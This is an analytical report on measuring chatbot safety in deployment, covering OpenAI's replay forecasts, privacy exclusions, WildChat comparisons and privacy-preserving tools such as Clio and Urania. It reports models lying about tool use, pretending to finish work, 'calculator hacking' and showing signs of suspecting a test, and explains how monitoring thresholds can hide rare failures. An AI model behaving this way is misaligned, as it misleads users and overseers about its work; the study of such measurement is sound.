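The study also covers only the "Thinking" versions of each model, which reason at length before they answer. In an August 2026 update to its GPT-5.6 system card, a report on a model's safety tests, OpenAI said it tests models at their lowest reasoning settings to capture the vast majority of usage. If those settings also made up most usage a few months earlier, the study left out most ChatGPT conversations before it applied any privacy rule. People may also choose a Thinking model for harder questions, so the failure rates of Thinking models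 may not apply to the faster versions.

Williams and colleagues did include Codex and employees in a separate experiment, which replayed about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff to forecast the behavior of GPT-5.5. Coding tasks are hard to replay because the model edits files, runs programs and contacts other computers, and an unreleased model could do real damage. The researchers therefore had another AI model imitate the responses its tools would give. When the imitating model had no extra information, an AI judge mistook the imitation for the real task in only 11.6% of comparisons. The rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the imitating model also had the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, a collection of past tool responses, and read-only access to online services.

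OpenAI used this approach again before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks produced 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A serious flag means the model did something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. The sample includes only tasks for which OpenAI could recover the conversation and the files. OpenAI cautions that the results do not directly measure safety for outside users, whose traffic differs from that of its staff.

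Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That is reassuring, though a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

### How well the forecasts did

Williams and colleagues measure the error of a forecast as a ratio, always dividing the larger rate by the smaller:

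error = max(forecast ÷ actual, actual ÷ forecast)

The error is a ratio, so a perfect forecast has an error of 1. If the actual rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 both have an error of 1.5. A ratio suits these data because some failures are more than a hundred times as common as others. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers add half a failure to each count and one to the number of replies, so zero failures in 200,000 replies counts as a rate of 0.25 per 100,000.

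The measure treats forecasts that are too high and too low alike, but for a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release, a forecast that is too low is worse. For GPT-5.4, eight of the eleven forecasts for forbidden content were too low, two were too high and one was exactly right.

The table shows six of the 20 forecasts, with rates per 100,000 replies. The last column shows the error from assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2.

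| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error of forecast | Error if assumed unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

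In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. GPT-5.1 was the first model to do it, and a replay would have revealed the behavior before release. But for GPT-5.4, the forecast was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

Deployment Simulation was best at predicting the direction of large changes. Across the three releases, the rate of a type of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12. The exception was sexual content in GPT-5.2, which the simulation predicted would fall but which rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. OpenAI's older set of difficult prompts gave the correct direction in 7 of the 13. With small changes included, the simulation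 was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

The forecasts also correlated strongly with the actual rates across 60 combinations of model and failure, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But much of this correlation exists because some failures are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts, and of about 0.87 if we instead assume that failure rates stayed the same as GPT-5.2's.

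Williams and colleagues predicted in advance that the simulation would beat the assumption of unchanged rates, but in a formal test it didn't (p = 0.66). The test penalizes a forecast according to how improbable it makes the actual count, so the result depends mostly on common failures. The simulation did much better on lying about tools and much worse on made-up facts. These differences roughly canceled out, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

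The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. This makes it more useful than the overall result suggests, because a developer can't foresee a change by assuming there won't be one. But developers don't know before release which rates will change, so they can't tell which of the two forecasts to trust.

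### Errors from the software and from the choice of conversations

A forecast for GPT-5.4 can be wrong because the simulation doesn't match the conditions in which the model is used (its search tool may behave differently, for example), or because people have different conversations with GPT-5.4 than they had with GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by also having GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own traffic, which they could do only after release.

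If GPT-5.4 fails at a different rate when it replays its own conversations than it did the first time, the cause must be the simulated environment. If it fails at different rates on its own conversations and on GPT-5.2's, both in the simulation, the cause must be the choice of conversations. The two ratios multiply to give the whole error:

forecast ÷ actual = (replay of old conversations ÷ replay of own conversations) × (replay of own conversations ÷ actual)

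The errors can therefore cancel. If using older conversations doubles the estimated failure rate and simulating the environment halves it, the forecast will match the true rate despite both errors.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5. The main suspected cause is that OpenAI ran the simulation on different software from the live product, a mismatch it has since fixed. The choice of conversations caused less error, and Williams and colleagues think that using only the most recent ones would reduce it further.

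Masking may account for part of the environment error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) provides some evidence for this. In the simulation, GPT-5.5 appeared to make up facts more often than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI believes that removing identifying details may have caused false alarms and affected the two models differently. The grader counts a fact as made up if the model states it as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't. A model that sees a placeholder instead of a name may guess, note in its reasoning that it is guessing, and then answer as if it knew. If this happens more often with one model than the other, masking will distort the comparison between them as well as each model's estimated rate.

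Later checks have been less complete. In the July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's replays of its own conversations had a median error of 1.5. But OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since then. Of the ChatGPT forecasts OpenAI had checked by the time of the system card, only those for GPT-5.4 were made before the researchers knew the outcome.

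### Why accurate forecasts can't reveal bias from the exclusions

Every rate in these comparisons comes from eligible conversations. The check after release will show whether a forecast is wrong about eligible traffic, but it can't show whether the forecast is wrong about ChatGPT use as a whole, because the "actual" rate leaves out the same kinds of conversations as the forecast.

Suppose the forecast for unsafe help with self-harm had exactly matched GPT-5.4's actual rate of 3.7 per 100,000 eligible replies. If excluded conversations made up a tenth of all use and this failure was ten times as common in them, the rate across all use would be 0.9 × 3.7 + 0.1 × 37 = 7.0, almost twice the forecast. The published data fit equally well with the failure being a tenth as common in the excluded conversations, in which case the overall rate would be 3.4 and the forecast would be slightly too high.

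Splitting the error into two parts doesn't reveal the effect of leaving conversations out either. The part due to the choice of conversations compares eligible traffic from two periods, so it measures how much eligible conversations changed between the two models, not how much they differ from the ones OpenAI left out.

The same limit applies to the 12 out of 13 directions that the simulation predicted correctly. They show that it can predict whether a failure will become more common among people who share their data. A new model could improve for those people and get worse for others, for example if OpenAI corrected only the failures it could see in eligible conversations.

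The exclusions can cause a visible forecast error if they change between the forecast and the check. Suppose many people with sensitive questions switch off data sharing in the weeks after a release. Eligible traffic will then contain fewer sensitive questions, its failure rate will probably fall, and the forecast will look too high even though the model and its users behave as before. Williams and colleagues mention privacy updates as one of several changes that could make past conversations a poor guide to future ones. They don't discuss whether users whose conversations are included already differed from those whose conversations are excluded.

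The researchers limit their claims to the filtered traffic, but OpenAI's article for general readers is less careful. It presents the method as a remedy for selection bias because the prompts are "representative of recent usage". It mentions that the data come only from users who allow their data to be used, but not that the study left out Temporary Chats, business customers and conversations with attachments. Sampling at random from eligible conversations removes the bias of choosing prompts because they look dangerous, but not any bias from the rules about which conversations are eligible.

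### Forecasts for mental health and self-harm

Three of the 20 failures concern users in distress. The model may reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, encourage an unhealthy dependence on itself, or give unsafe help with self-harm. For all three, assuming unchanged rates gave better predictions than the simulation did.

| Failure, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
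|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Chance could explain two of these errors. If the forecasts used all of the roughly 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2, the self-harm forecast rested on about 11 failures and the delusions forecast on about six. With 11 failures, the true rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly twice the estimate, and with six the range is even wider. The emotional reliance forecast rested on about 21 failures, which is too many for chance to explain a threefold error.

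The simulation may have missed the rise in emotional reliance because it replaced only one reply, and dependence tends to build up over a conversation. In the replay, GPT-5.2 had written the earlier replies, perhaps in a cooler tone, whereas in real use GPT-5.4's own earlier replies would already have encouraged the user to rely on it. Another possible explanation is that more people began to use ChatGPT for company between December and March. Replaying whole conversations with a simulated user would help test the first explanation, although preliminary experiments with several replies did not look promising.

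OpenAI also tests for these failures with simulated users designed to make the conversation difficult. The table shows the share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules, calculated from scores OpenAI published in July 2026.

| Subject | GPT-5.2, difficult tests | GPT-5.4, difficult tests | Change in eligible traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 2.5% | 1.5% | Up by a factor of 1.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 4.7% | 1.5% | Up by a factor of 2.5 |
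| Self-harm | 4.5% | 2.3% | Down by a factor of 1.4 |

GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.2 on all three tests but worse on two of the three subjects in real conversations. The comparison is not exact, because the scores may come from later versions of the models and the tests leave out some of the live product's safeguards. Even so, the check on real traffic showed that failures involving emotional reliance became two and a half times as common, and neither the difficult tests nor the replay would have warned OpenAI of this rise.

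That check covers only eligible traffic. The exclusions are most likely to matter on these subjects, because someone who confides suicidal thoughts has an obvious reason to choose a Temporary Chat or switch off data sharing. The eligible sample contained about 26 cases of unsafe help with self-harm in 700,000 conversations. Even if the excluded traffic was a small part of ChatGPT use, another 26 cases there for every 700,000 eligible conversations would double the total.

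### WildChat as a public substitute

Researchers outside OpenAI can replay WildChat's volunteered conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies in 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. They compared the failure rates with those in OpenAI's own traffic.

The average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat were also right about which of two models would fail less often in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. These results are respectable for conversations that are two or three years old. They suggest that an outsider can tell common failures from rare ones, but will often be wrong about which of two similar models is safer.

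The companion article by Sheahan and Carroll describes the same experiment but reports somewhat different figures.

| | Paper | Companion article |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Kinds of failure | 20 | 19 |
| Average error for misaligned behavior, if the grader sees the model's reasoning | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| The same, if the grader doesn't see the reasoning | 3.1 | 4.0 |
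| Size of WildChat errors relative to those with private data | 1.4 times (2.44 ÷ 1.75) | 1.86 times |

Sheahan and Carroll attribute the differences to the two additional models. The lists of failures also differ slightly. The article includes dangerous biological information, while the paper includes sexual content involving minors and signs that the model is treating the conversation as a possible test. The comparisons in the last row also differ. The paper compares WildChat with forecasts from recent private conversations, while the article compares it with replays of a model's own conversations, which naturally give results closer to the actual rates.

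WildChat did much worse on six failures that mostly arise when a model works with tools or on long tasks:

- calculator hacking
- lying about tools
- pretending to have finished work
- promising to work in the background
- making up facts
- hiding uncertainty

Errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other failures. The 37 can't be the same kind of average as the 3.6 in the table, because these six are among the eight misaligned behaviors averaged there. A few very large errors probably account for most of the difference between the six and the other failures. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of all their WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate, so only a handful can have been much further off. Errors for the six were also significantly larger on a statistical measure less sensitive to such extremes.

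The likely reason is that WildChat contains little of this kind of work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. A model is unlikely to lie about a tool in a conversation that gives it no reason to use one. But WildChat reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, so the weakness does not affect every model and failure equally.

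Because WildChat is public, it also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any behavior it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. The WildChat and Petri results ranked these models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because behavior in everyday conversations predicts behavior when the stakes are high, or because both rankings mostly reflect general quality, such as whether a model follows instructions and admits uncertainty. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 barely changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

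### What WildChat shows about volunteers

The test gives some reason to trust volunteered conversations. If people who agree to publish their chats asked completely different things from other users, forecasts from WildChat should have been much further off. The average error of 2.44 also includes the effects of age, different software and chance, so volunteering alone may account for only part of it.

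But the test only compares people who actively agreed to publication with people who did not object to training. The second group kept a ChatGPT setting that shares their data for model training, which is on by default on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. Neither group includes people who turned the setting off. If those people have more sensitive conversations, both samples will lack those conversations, and the two failure rates can still agree.

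The two biases that researchers suspect in WildChat may also offset each other. The average failure rate could be about right even if the collection contained too many erotic stories and forbidden requests and too few conversations about illness or suicide. An accurate average across 19 or 20 failures is therefore weak evidence that the estimates are accurate for distressed users.

WildChat is also too small to measure the rarest failures reliably. Even if it matched OpenAI's traffic perfectly, 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 would contain about four cases of unsafe help with self-harm, and by chance the count could be anywhere from one to eight. A real twofold difference in the rate between volunteers and other users would be almost impossible to detect.

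### Who opts out, and for what

Users can keep conversations out of OpenAI's training by switching off sharing for the whole account or by starting a Temporary Chat. These choices probably select conversations differently. Switching off sharing removes all of a person's later conversations, including harmless ones, while a Temporary Chat removes a single conversation that the user may have picked for its content. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Temporary Chats do not appear in the user's history or create memories. People may therefore also use them to hide a question from someone who shares their computer.

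Sharing is on by default, so many people who leave it on have never looked at the setting. This probably keeps the number of opt-outs down, which limits the possible error in estimated rates of common failures. But opting out takes effort, so the people who do it may be unusually worried about privacy or have unusually sensitive things to discuss.

Direct evidence about people who use Temporary Chats or opt out of training comes mainly from small studies of students. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), three students mentioned using Temporary Chats to protect sensitive information, and two mentioned opting out of training. This supports the suspicion that Temporary Chats contain more sensitive material than other conversations, but three students' reports are too few to establish how much more, or whether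 a model fails more often in those chats.

*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) examined students' privacy reasoning as they used a chatbot with a panel of privacy tools. Four students opted out, most because it was an easy way to protect their information from future uses. Another kept sharing after removing most of the important details from the text. If many people do this, conversations in the eligible sample may lack facts that a grader needs even before OpenAI masks anything.

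One student in the same study intended to opt out but decided to keep sharing after reading a description of the setting similar to ChatGPT's own. The wording of a settings page can therefore affect who is in an evaluation sample. If OpenAI rewrote the page between two releases, a measured failure rate could change even if the model and the questions people ask stayed the same.

Many people do discuss sensitive subjects with ChatGPT, however. In a survey of US ChatGPT users, *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that 47.0% had used it for advice on health and wellness, 35.3% for personal finances, 26.7% for mental-health support and 12.7% for legal guidance. Many did so despite clear reservations about privacy. Because sharing is on by default, many of these conversations probably end up in the eligible sample, so OpenAI's rates are unlikely to exclude sensitive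 subjects altogether.

The survey can't show how many of these users had opted out or used a Temporary Chat. It may also understate some uses, since respondents reported much less sexual role-play, creative writing and programming than studies of chat logs have found. People who won't admit to a use in a survey may also be the most likely to hide it from the company.

Some conversations whose users opted out are no more dangerous than the rest. A lawyer may switch off sharing to protect clients, and a programmer may do so to protect an employer's code. If most excluded conversations are of this kind, OpenAI's figures could overstate the rate of harassment or unsafe help with self-harm across all use, and provide little information about mistakes in legal or technical work.

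OpenAI could learn more about the traffic it leaves out without reading any conversation from after a person opted out. According to its help page, switching off sharing affects only new conversations. The company could therefore have an AI grader check the earlier eligible conversations of users who later opted out, and compare the failure rate with that of users who kept sharing. If the rates were similar, bias from opt-outs would be less of a concern. If the users who later opted out had, say, three times the rate of failures involving self-harm, OpenAI would have a first estimate of the ratio that its forecasts can't supply. The estimate would probably understate the difference, because people may write differently once they feel protected, and it would not cover Temporary Chats. Some of these users might object to the study, which is a reason for OpenAI to publish only the two rates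 and to tell users about the practice in advance.

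## Anthropic's Clio and other systems that report only large groups

Anthropic introduced Clio, the tool behind its study of disempowerment, in December 2024 to learn how people use its Claude models. OpenAI leaves some conversations out before grading, whereas Clio analyzes every conversation in a sample and then withholds any group that is too small, so its main losses come at the end. This threshold protects people whose situation is unusual enough to identify them, but it can also hide dangerous behavior that is just as unusual. Google researchers have since built Urania, Calliope and SHIP, which replace Clio's informal privacy protections with a mathematical guarantee, and their tests give some idea of how much detail is lost as a result.

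### How Clio turns conversations into groups

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process with five main steps:

1. An AI model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, in at most two sentences. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places, contact details and all other proper nouns.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, then sorts summaries with similar numbers into groups called clusters.
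3. Software discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A stronger model writes a title and a short description for each remaining cluster. It reads 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries from outside it, so that it can tell what sets the group apart.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

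Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly, so a description that pointed to a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees would fail the final check. They estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

A rule that requires a minimum number of accounts can remove a group that has many conversations. If three people each talked to Claude about the same delusion once a day for a month, they would produce about 90 conversations, but a minimum of even ten accounts would hide them all.

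### Accuracy on invented conversations

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's grouping on 19,476 conversations that Claude had written on 20 known subjects. Clio formed its own clusters and then assigned each one to a subject. It placed 94% of the conversations correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy across 15 languages ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. The test did not include Yoruba, Hausa or Swahili, and in real traffic, conversations in a rare language may be too few for Clio to report as a group.

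Each subject had nearly 1,000 conversations on average, so the test is weak evidence of how Clio handles subjects with only 20. Clio was also less accurate on the material that matters most for safety, scoring 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations about subjects such as making illegal drugs. Tamkin and colleagues think that Claude's tendency to avoid such subjects lowered the quality of the invented conversations and of Clio's analysis. Some of the subjects also overlapped, which made it harder to assign conversations correctly.

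Anthropic staff checked the first step separately by comparing 200 real conversations with their summaries, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main problem was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out some of the user's requests. They usually kept the more harmful requests, so the omissions matter less if the purpose is to find dangerous behavior.

### The privacy audit

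To test Clio's privacy protections, Tamkin and colleagues had an AI auditor look for private information in an analysis of 5,000 conversations. It found some in about 10% of the original conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The auditor had correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples.

However, the finding of no leaks may rest on only about 50 descriptions, if the 5,000 conversations formed clusters of 100, the average used in the paper's cost estimate. Finding no leaks in 50 descriptions is consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 6%. A table in the paper gives the sample as 25,000 conversations, which would lower that limit to about 1%. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, have since extracted private information from summaries like Clio's, so weaker protection also carries a privacy risk.

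### A behavior that occurs 20 times in a million

If a model tells users to stop taking a prescribed medicine in 1 of every 50,000 conversations, a sample of a million will contain about 20 cases. If the minimum cluster size is 50 conversations, a figure chosen for illustration, the system will not report a cluster made up of these cases. A failure as common as GPT-5.4's unsafe help with self-harm, at 3.7 per 100,000 answers, would produce about 37 cases, which is also below the minimum.

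A larger sample can solve this problem because the minimum stays fixed while the number of conversations on each topic grows. A sample of 2.5 million would contain 50 cases on average, and one of about 3.1 million would have a 95% chance of containing at least 50. A larger sample can't correct the bias from a filter that drops conversations for their content.

But the cases might not form a cluster of their own. In its main study of how people use Claude, Anthropic had Clio group conversations by the user's task, so bad advice about medicines could be scattered across clusters on depression, pregnancy, blood pressure and side effects. Even if all 20 cases ended up in one cluster of 400 conversations about side effects, the model that names the cluster would get summaries of only two or three of them in its random sample of 50, and it is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the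 summaries rather than one or two. The cases would pass the minimum, but nobody reading the description would know they were there.

Breaking results down further, such as by month, creates more groups that are too small to report. A cluster of 600 conversations over a year averages 50 a month, so if the minimum is 50, random variation would hide it in about half of the months. An analyst who treated the missing months as zeros would wrongly conclude that the topic repeatedly disappeared and returned.

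### Safety investigations without the minimums

Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit when it uses Clio to investigate misuse. Investigators can also trace a cluster back to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorized staff may see these results. This practice suggests that the protections would make dangerous behavior harder to find, but outsiders see only results filtered by them.

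Grouping can also reveal abuse that nobody would notice by grading conversations one at a time. Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but they were part of a spam operation, and the company removed the accounts.

Even with the minimums switched off, Clio isn't good at finding isolated cases. Tamkin and colleagues list "rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns", such as a single example of extreme misuse, among the method's fundamental limits. A conversation with no similar ones to join ends up in a cluster about something else. They also warn that Clio can't prove a behavior is absent.

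### Mistakes by Anthropic's safety classifiers

Anthropic also runs classifiers that automatically flag conversations that may break its rules. To check them, Tamkin and colleagues had an AI model rate 500,000 randomly sampled conversations on a scale from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. They compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so one measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other.

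Some clusters had many flags but low ratings, which suggests false alarms. These included:

- requests for help with résumés and job applications
- programming questions related to security or networks
- combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons

Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the personal details in résumés resembled attempts to track or target someone, which Anthropic forbids.

Other clusters had high ratings but few flags. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a summary for general readers, reports that the classifiers sometimes missed forbidden content when a user asked for a translation. The paper specifies that the content was sexually explicit. The classifiers also flagged only 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

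A developer who used these classifiers to remove sensitive material before an evaluation would therefore drop harmless résumé help and keep some translations of explicit text.

In this comparison, Tamkin and colleagues treated the AI ratings as correct, although these correlated well but not perfectly with human ratings (0.84 on 200 conversations). Comparing averages also reveals only mistakes that affect much of a cluster. One dangerous conversation among 500 harmless ones barely changes the cluster's average rating, so the comparison wouldn't show that a classifier had missed it. A missed conversation doesn't necessarily contain a harmful answer either, because Claude may have refused.

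### The minimums in current studies

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights and also runs it for outside research partners. It tells these partners that the system drops any cluster with fewer than "a minimum number of conversations or accounts", a phrase that doesn't specify the number. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that the rule also covers intersections, such as one topic within one type of user. Anthropic staff reviewed every cluster name and description by hand before the researchers received them.

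Without knowing the minimum group size, a reader can't tell whether a missing topic never came up or was too rare to report. In a sample of 750,000 conversations, a minimum of 50 would hide any topic rarer than 1 in 15,000, and a minimum of 500 any topic rarer than 1 in 1,500. Tamkin and colleagues withhold the number of clusters because it could help people work out how much coordinated abuse would escape notice. That reason may also apply to the minimums, but less strongly, because investigators work without them.

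In its June 2026 report on AI in the economy, Anthropic (2026) published finer results than before, with separate monthly figures for different products, and sampled conversations at a higher rate. Finer divisions leave fewer conversations in each group, but a higher sampling rate counteracts this, so how much readers can see depends on which effect is larger.

### What differential privacy guarantees

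A fixed minimum can reveal that a single conversation exists. If a report includes only topics that appear in at least 50 conversations, and 49 mention a rare disease, one more would put the disease in the report. Anyone who knew about the first 49 would then learn that another exists. Differential privacy prevents such certainty by adding random noise to the count before comparing it with the minimum.

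The guarantee compares two datasets that differ by one conversation. For any possible result,

probability with the conversation ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, adding the conversation can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely. The factor is 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. The second number, δ, is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails, often one in a million.

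Urania, Calliope and SHIP all apply this guarantee to single records. Someone with ten conversations about the same illness gets weaker protection, because the factors multiply. At ε = 1 for each conversation, the limit for all ten together is the same factor of 22,000. The Urania and Calliope papers both name protection for a user's whole history as a next step.

### Which topics pass the noisy minimum

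In *URANIA*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use the noisy minimum to decide which keywords the system may use. Each conversation can contribute up to c keywords. Software counts how many conversations contain each keyword, adds noise, and releases the keyword only if the result exceeds a threshold T:

T = (1/a) × ln[(e^a + 2d − 1) / ((e^a + 1) × d)], rounded up

Here a = ε/c and d = δ/c. If c = 5, ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001, then a = 0.2, d = 0.0000002 and T = 66. The noise is usually a few units in either direction but can be larger, so a keyword's chance of release rises gradually with the number of conversations that contain it.

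| Conversations with the keyword | Chance of release |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50 | 2% |
| 66 | 45% |
| 80 | 97% |
| 100 | 99.9% |

A behavior that occurs 20 times in a million conversations would almost certainly disappear. With ε = 10, the threshold T falls to 8 and the behavior's keyword would almost certainly pass. With ε = 0.1, T rises to 541, so a keyword would need to occur in roughly 1 of every 1,850 conversations to have an even chance. The behavior is even less likely to appear if its conversations produce different keywords. If half of the 20 conversations produce "overdose" and half produce "too many pills", each keyword has a count of only ten.

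### What Urania loses

Like Clio, Urania first summarizes conversations and groups them into clusters, but it adds noise when it chooses the cluster centers and again when it counts each cluster's members. An AI model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200. Urania adds noise again, and a model writes each cluster's description using only the most frequent keywords. The model doesn't receive the conversations at this stage, so the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on a model following an instruction to leave out names.

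Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how many topics it captured out of those found by a simplified, unprotected version of Clio. The total ε in the table is the sum of the ε values for clustering, counting cluster members and choosing each cluster's keywords.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Topics captured |
|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | 90.7% |
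| Very low | 16 | 72.3% |
| Low | 13 | 46.1% |
| Medium | 7 | 27.1% |
| High | 4 | 7.8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low privacy setting to 300 at the high one. Even the high setting gives a fairly weak privacy guarantee, because a total ε of 4 allows one conversation to make a result up to about 55 times as likely.

The most worrying drop for an evaluator is the first, between the very low and low settings. The number of clusters fell by only 11%, but the share of topics captured fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation, though they could not determine which. If a model failed most often in those conversations, the reported topics would make its use look safer than it was.

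Some of the loss comes from the method rather than from privacy. At the low setting, the share of topics captured rose from 46.1% to 58.9% when an AI model, instead of a word-frequency formula, proposed the keyword list.

Broad descriptions can also hide a conversation that is still in the results. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The unprotected system filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", but Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

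An AI judge nonetheless preferred Urania's descriptions 62% to 70% of the time. Liu and colleagues think that the judge may have mistaken breadth for completeness and that people would notice the missing detail more readily. In a separate test, neither system's descriptions summarized individual conversations well, with both averaging below 1.4 out of 5.

### Calliope builds topics from common keywords

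*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) avoids the clustering step that caused much of Urania's trouble. An AI model summarizes each conversation and extracts five keywords from it. Software releases only keywords whose noisy counts pass a threshold, and a model uses them to propose a list of topics. The model then assigns every conversation to a topic, and the process repeats within each topic to find narrower ones. Stronger privacy lets fewer keywords through, so the topics become broader but still make sense.

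If no keyword passes, the model uses its general knowledge to list topics that people might discuss. The list may look sensible even though it isn't based on the actual conversations, and it would omit any kind of failure that nobody has seen before.

A rare keyword can pass the threshold and still have no effect on the topics, because the model is prompted to focus on the largest groups when proposing topics, even if a few keywords don't fit. Conversations that match no topic go into a leftover group. The system tries to divide this group at the next level, where it may find a moderately rare topic it missed before.

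Cohen and colleagues compared Calliope with their own versions of Clio and Urania on six public datasets, using ε values of 0.1, 1 and 10. AI judges matched conversations to the right description more often with Calliope than with Urania, and human raters tended to prefer Calliope's results. The advantage was clearest under strong privacy, where Urania had trouble producing a reasonable number of clusters. But the tests measured whether the groups and their names made sense, not how many rare topics disappeared. The datasets also consisted of requests to digital assistants, banking questions, tweets, film reviews and news articles, not long conversations with a chatbot.

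Calliope produces better topics than Urania but costs more to run. On the largest dataset, which has over a million short requests, a run cost about $175 with Calliope and $40 with Urania.

### SHIP needs the questions in advance

In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) instead start with what analysts want to know. For WildChat, the volunteered ChatGPT conversations, the researchers asked about users' aims, subjects and requirements and about how the assistant responded. SHIP creates as many as three levels of categories for each attribute. It then releases an artificial table with roughly the same statistics as the real data, which analysts can query as often as they like without weakening the privacy guarantee.

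SHIP discovers a category in the data only if its noisy count reaches

1 + σ × z

where σ is the typical size of the noise and z depends on δ. For δ = one in a million, z is about 4.75. If σ = 10, the threshold is about 49, and a category with 100 conversations is almost certain to pass. But SHIP divides its privacy allowance equally among all attributes and levels. With four attributes and three levels there are 12 parts, which increases the noise by a factor of √12, to about 35. The threshold rises to about 182, and the same category has less than a 1% chance. Each extra attribute an analyst asks about therefore makes rare categories harder to find for all the others.

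An AI model generates further categories from general knowledge to fill the gaps, and software keeps those that fit enough conversations. At ε = 1 on WildChat, categories discovered in the data covered 84% of conversations at the broadest level but 47% at the narrowest. The model's generated categories covered another 38% there. The remaining 16% went into "none", for conversations that did not mention the attribute, or "other", for conversations whose categories were too rare.

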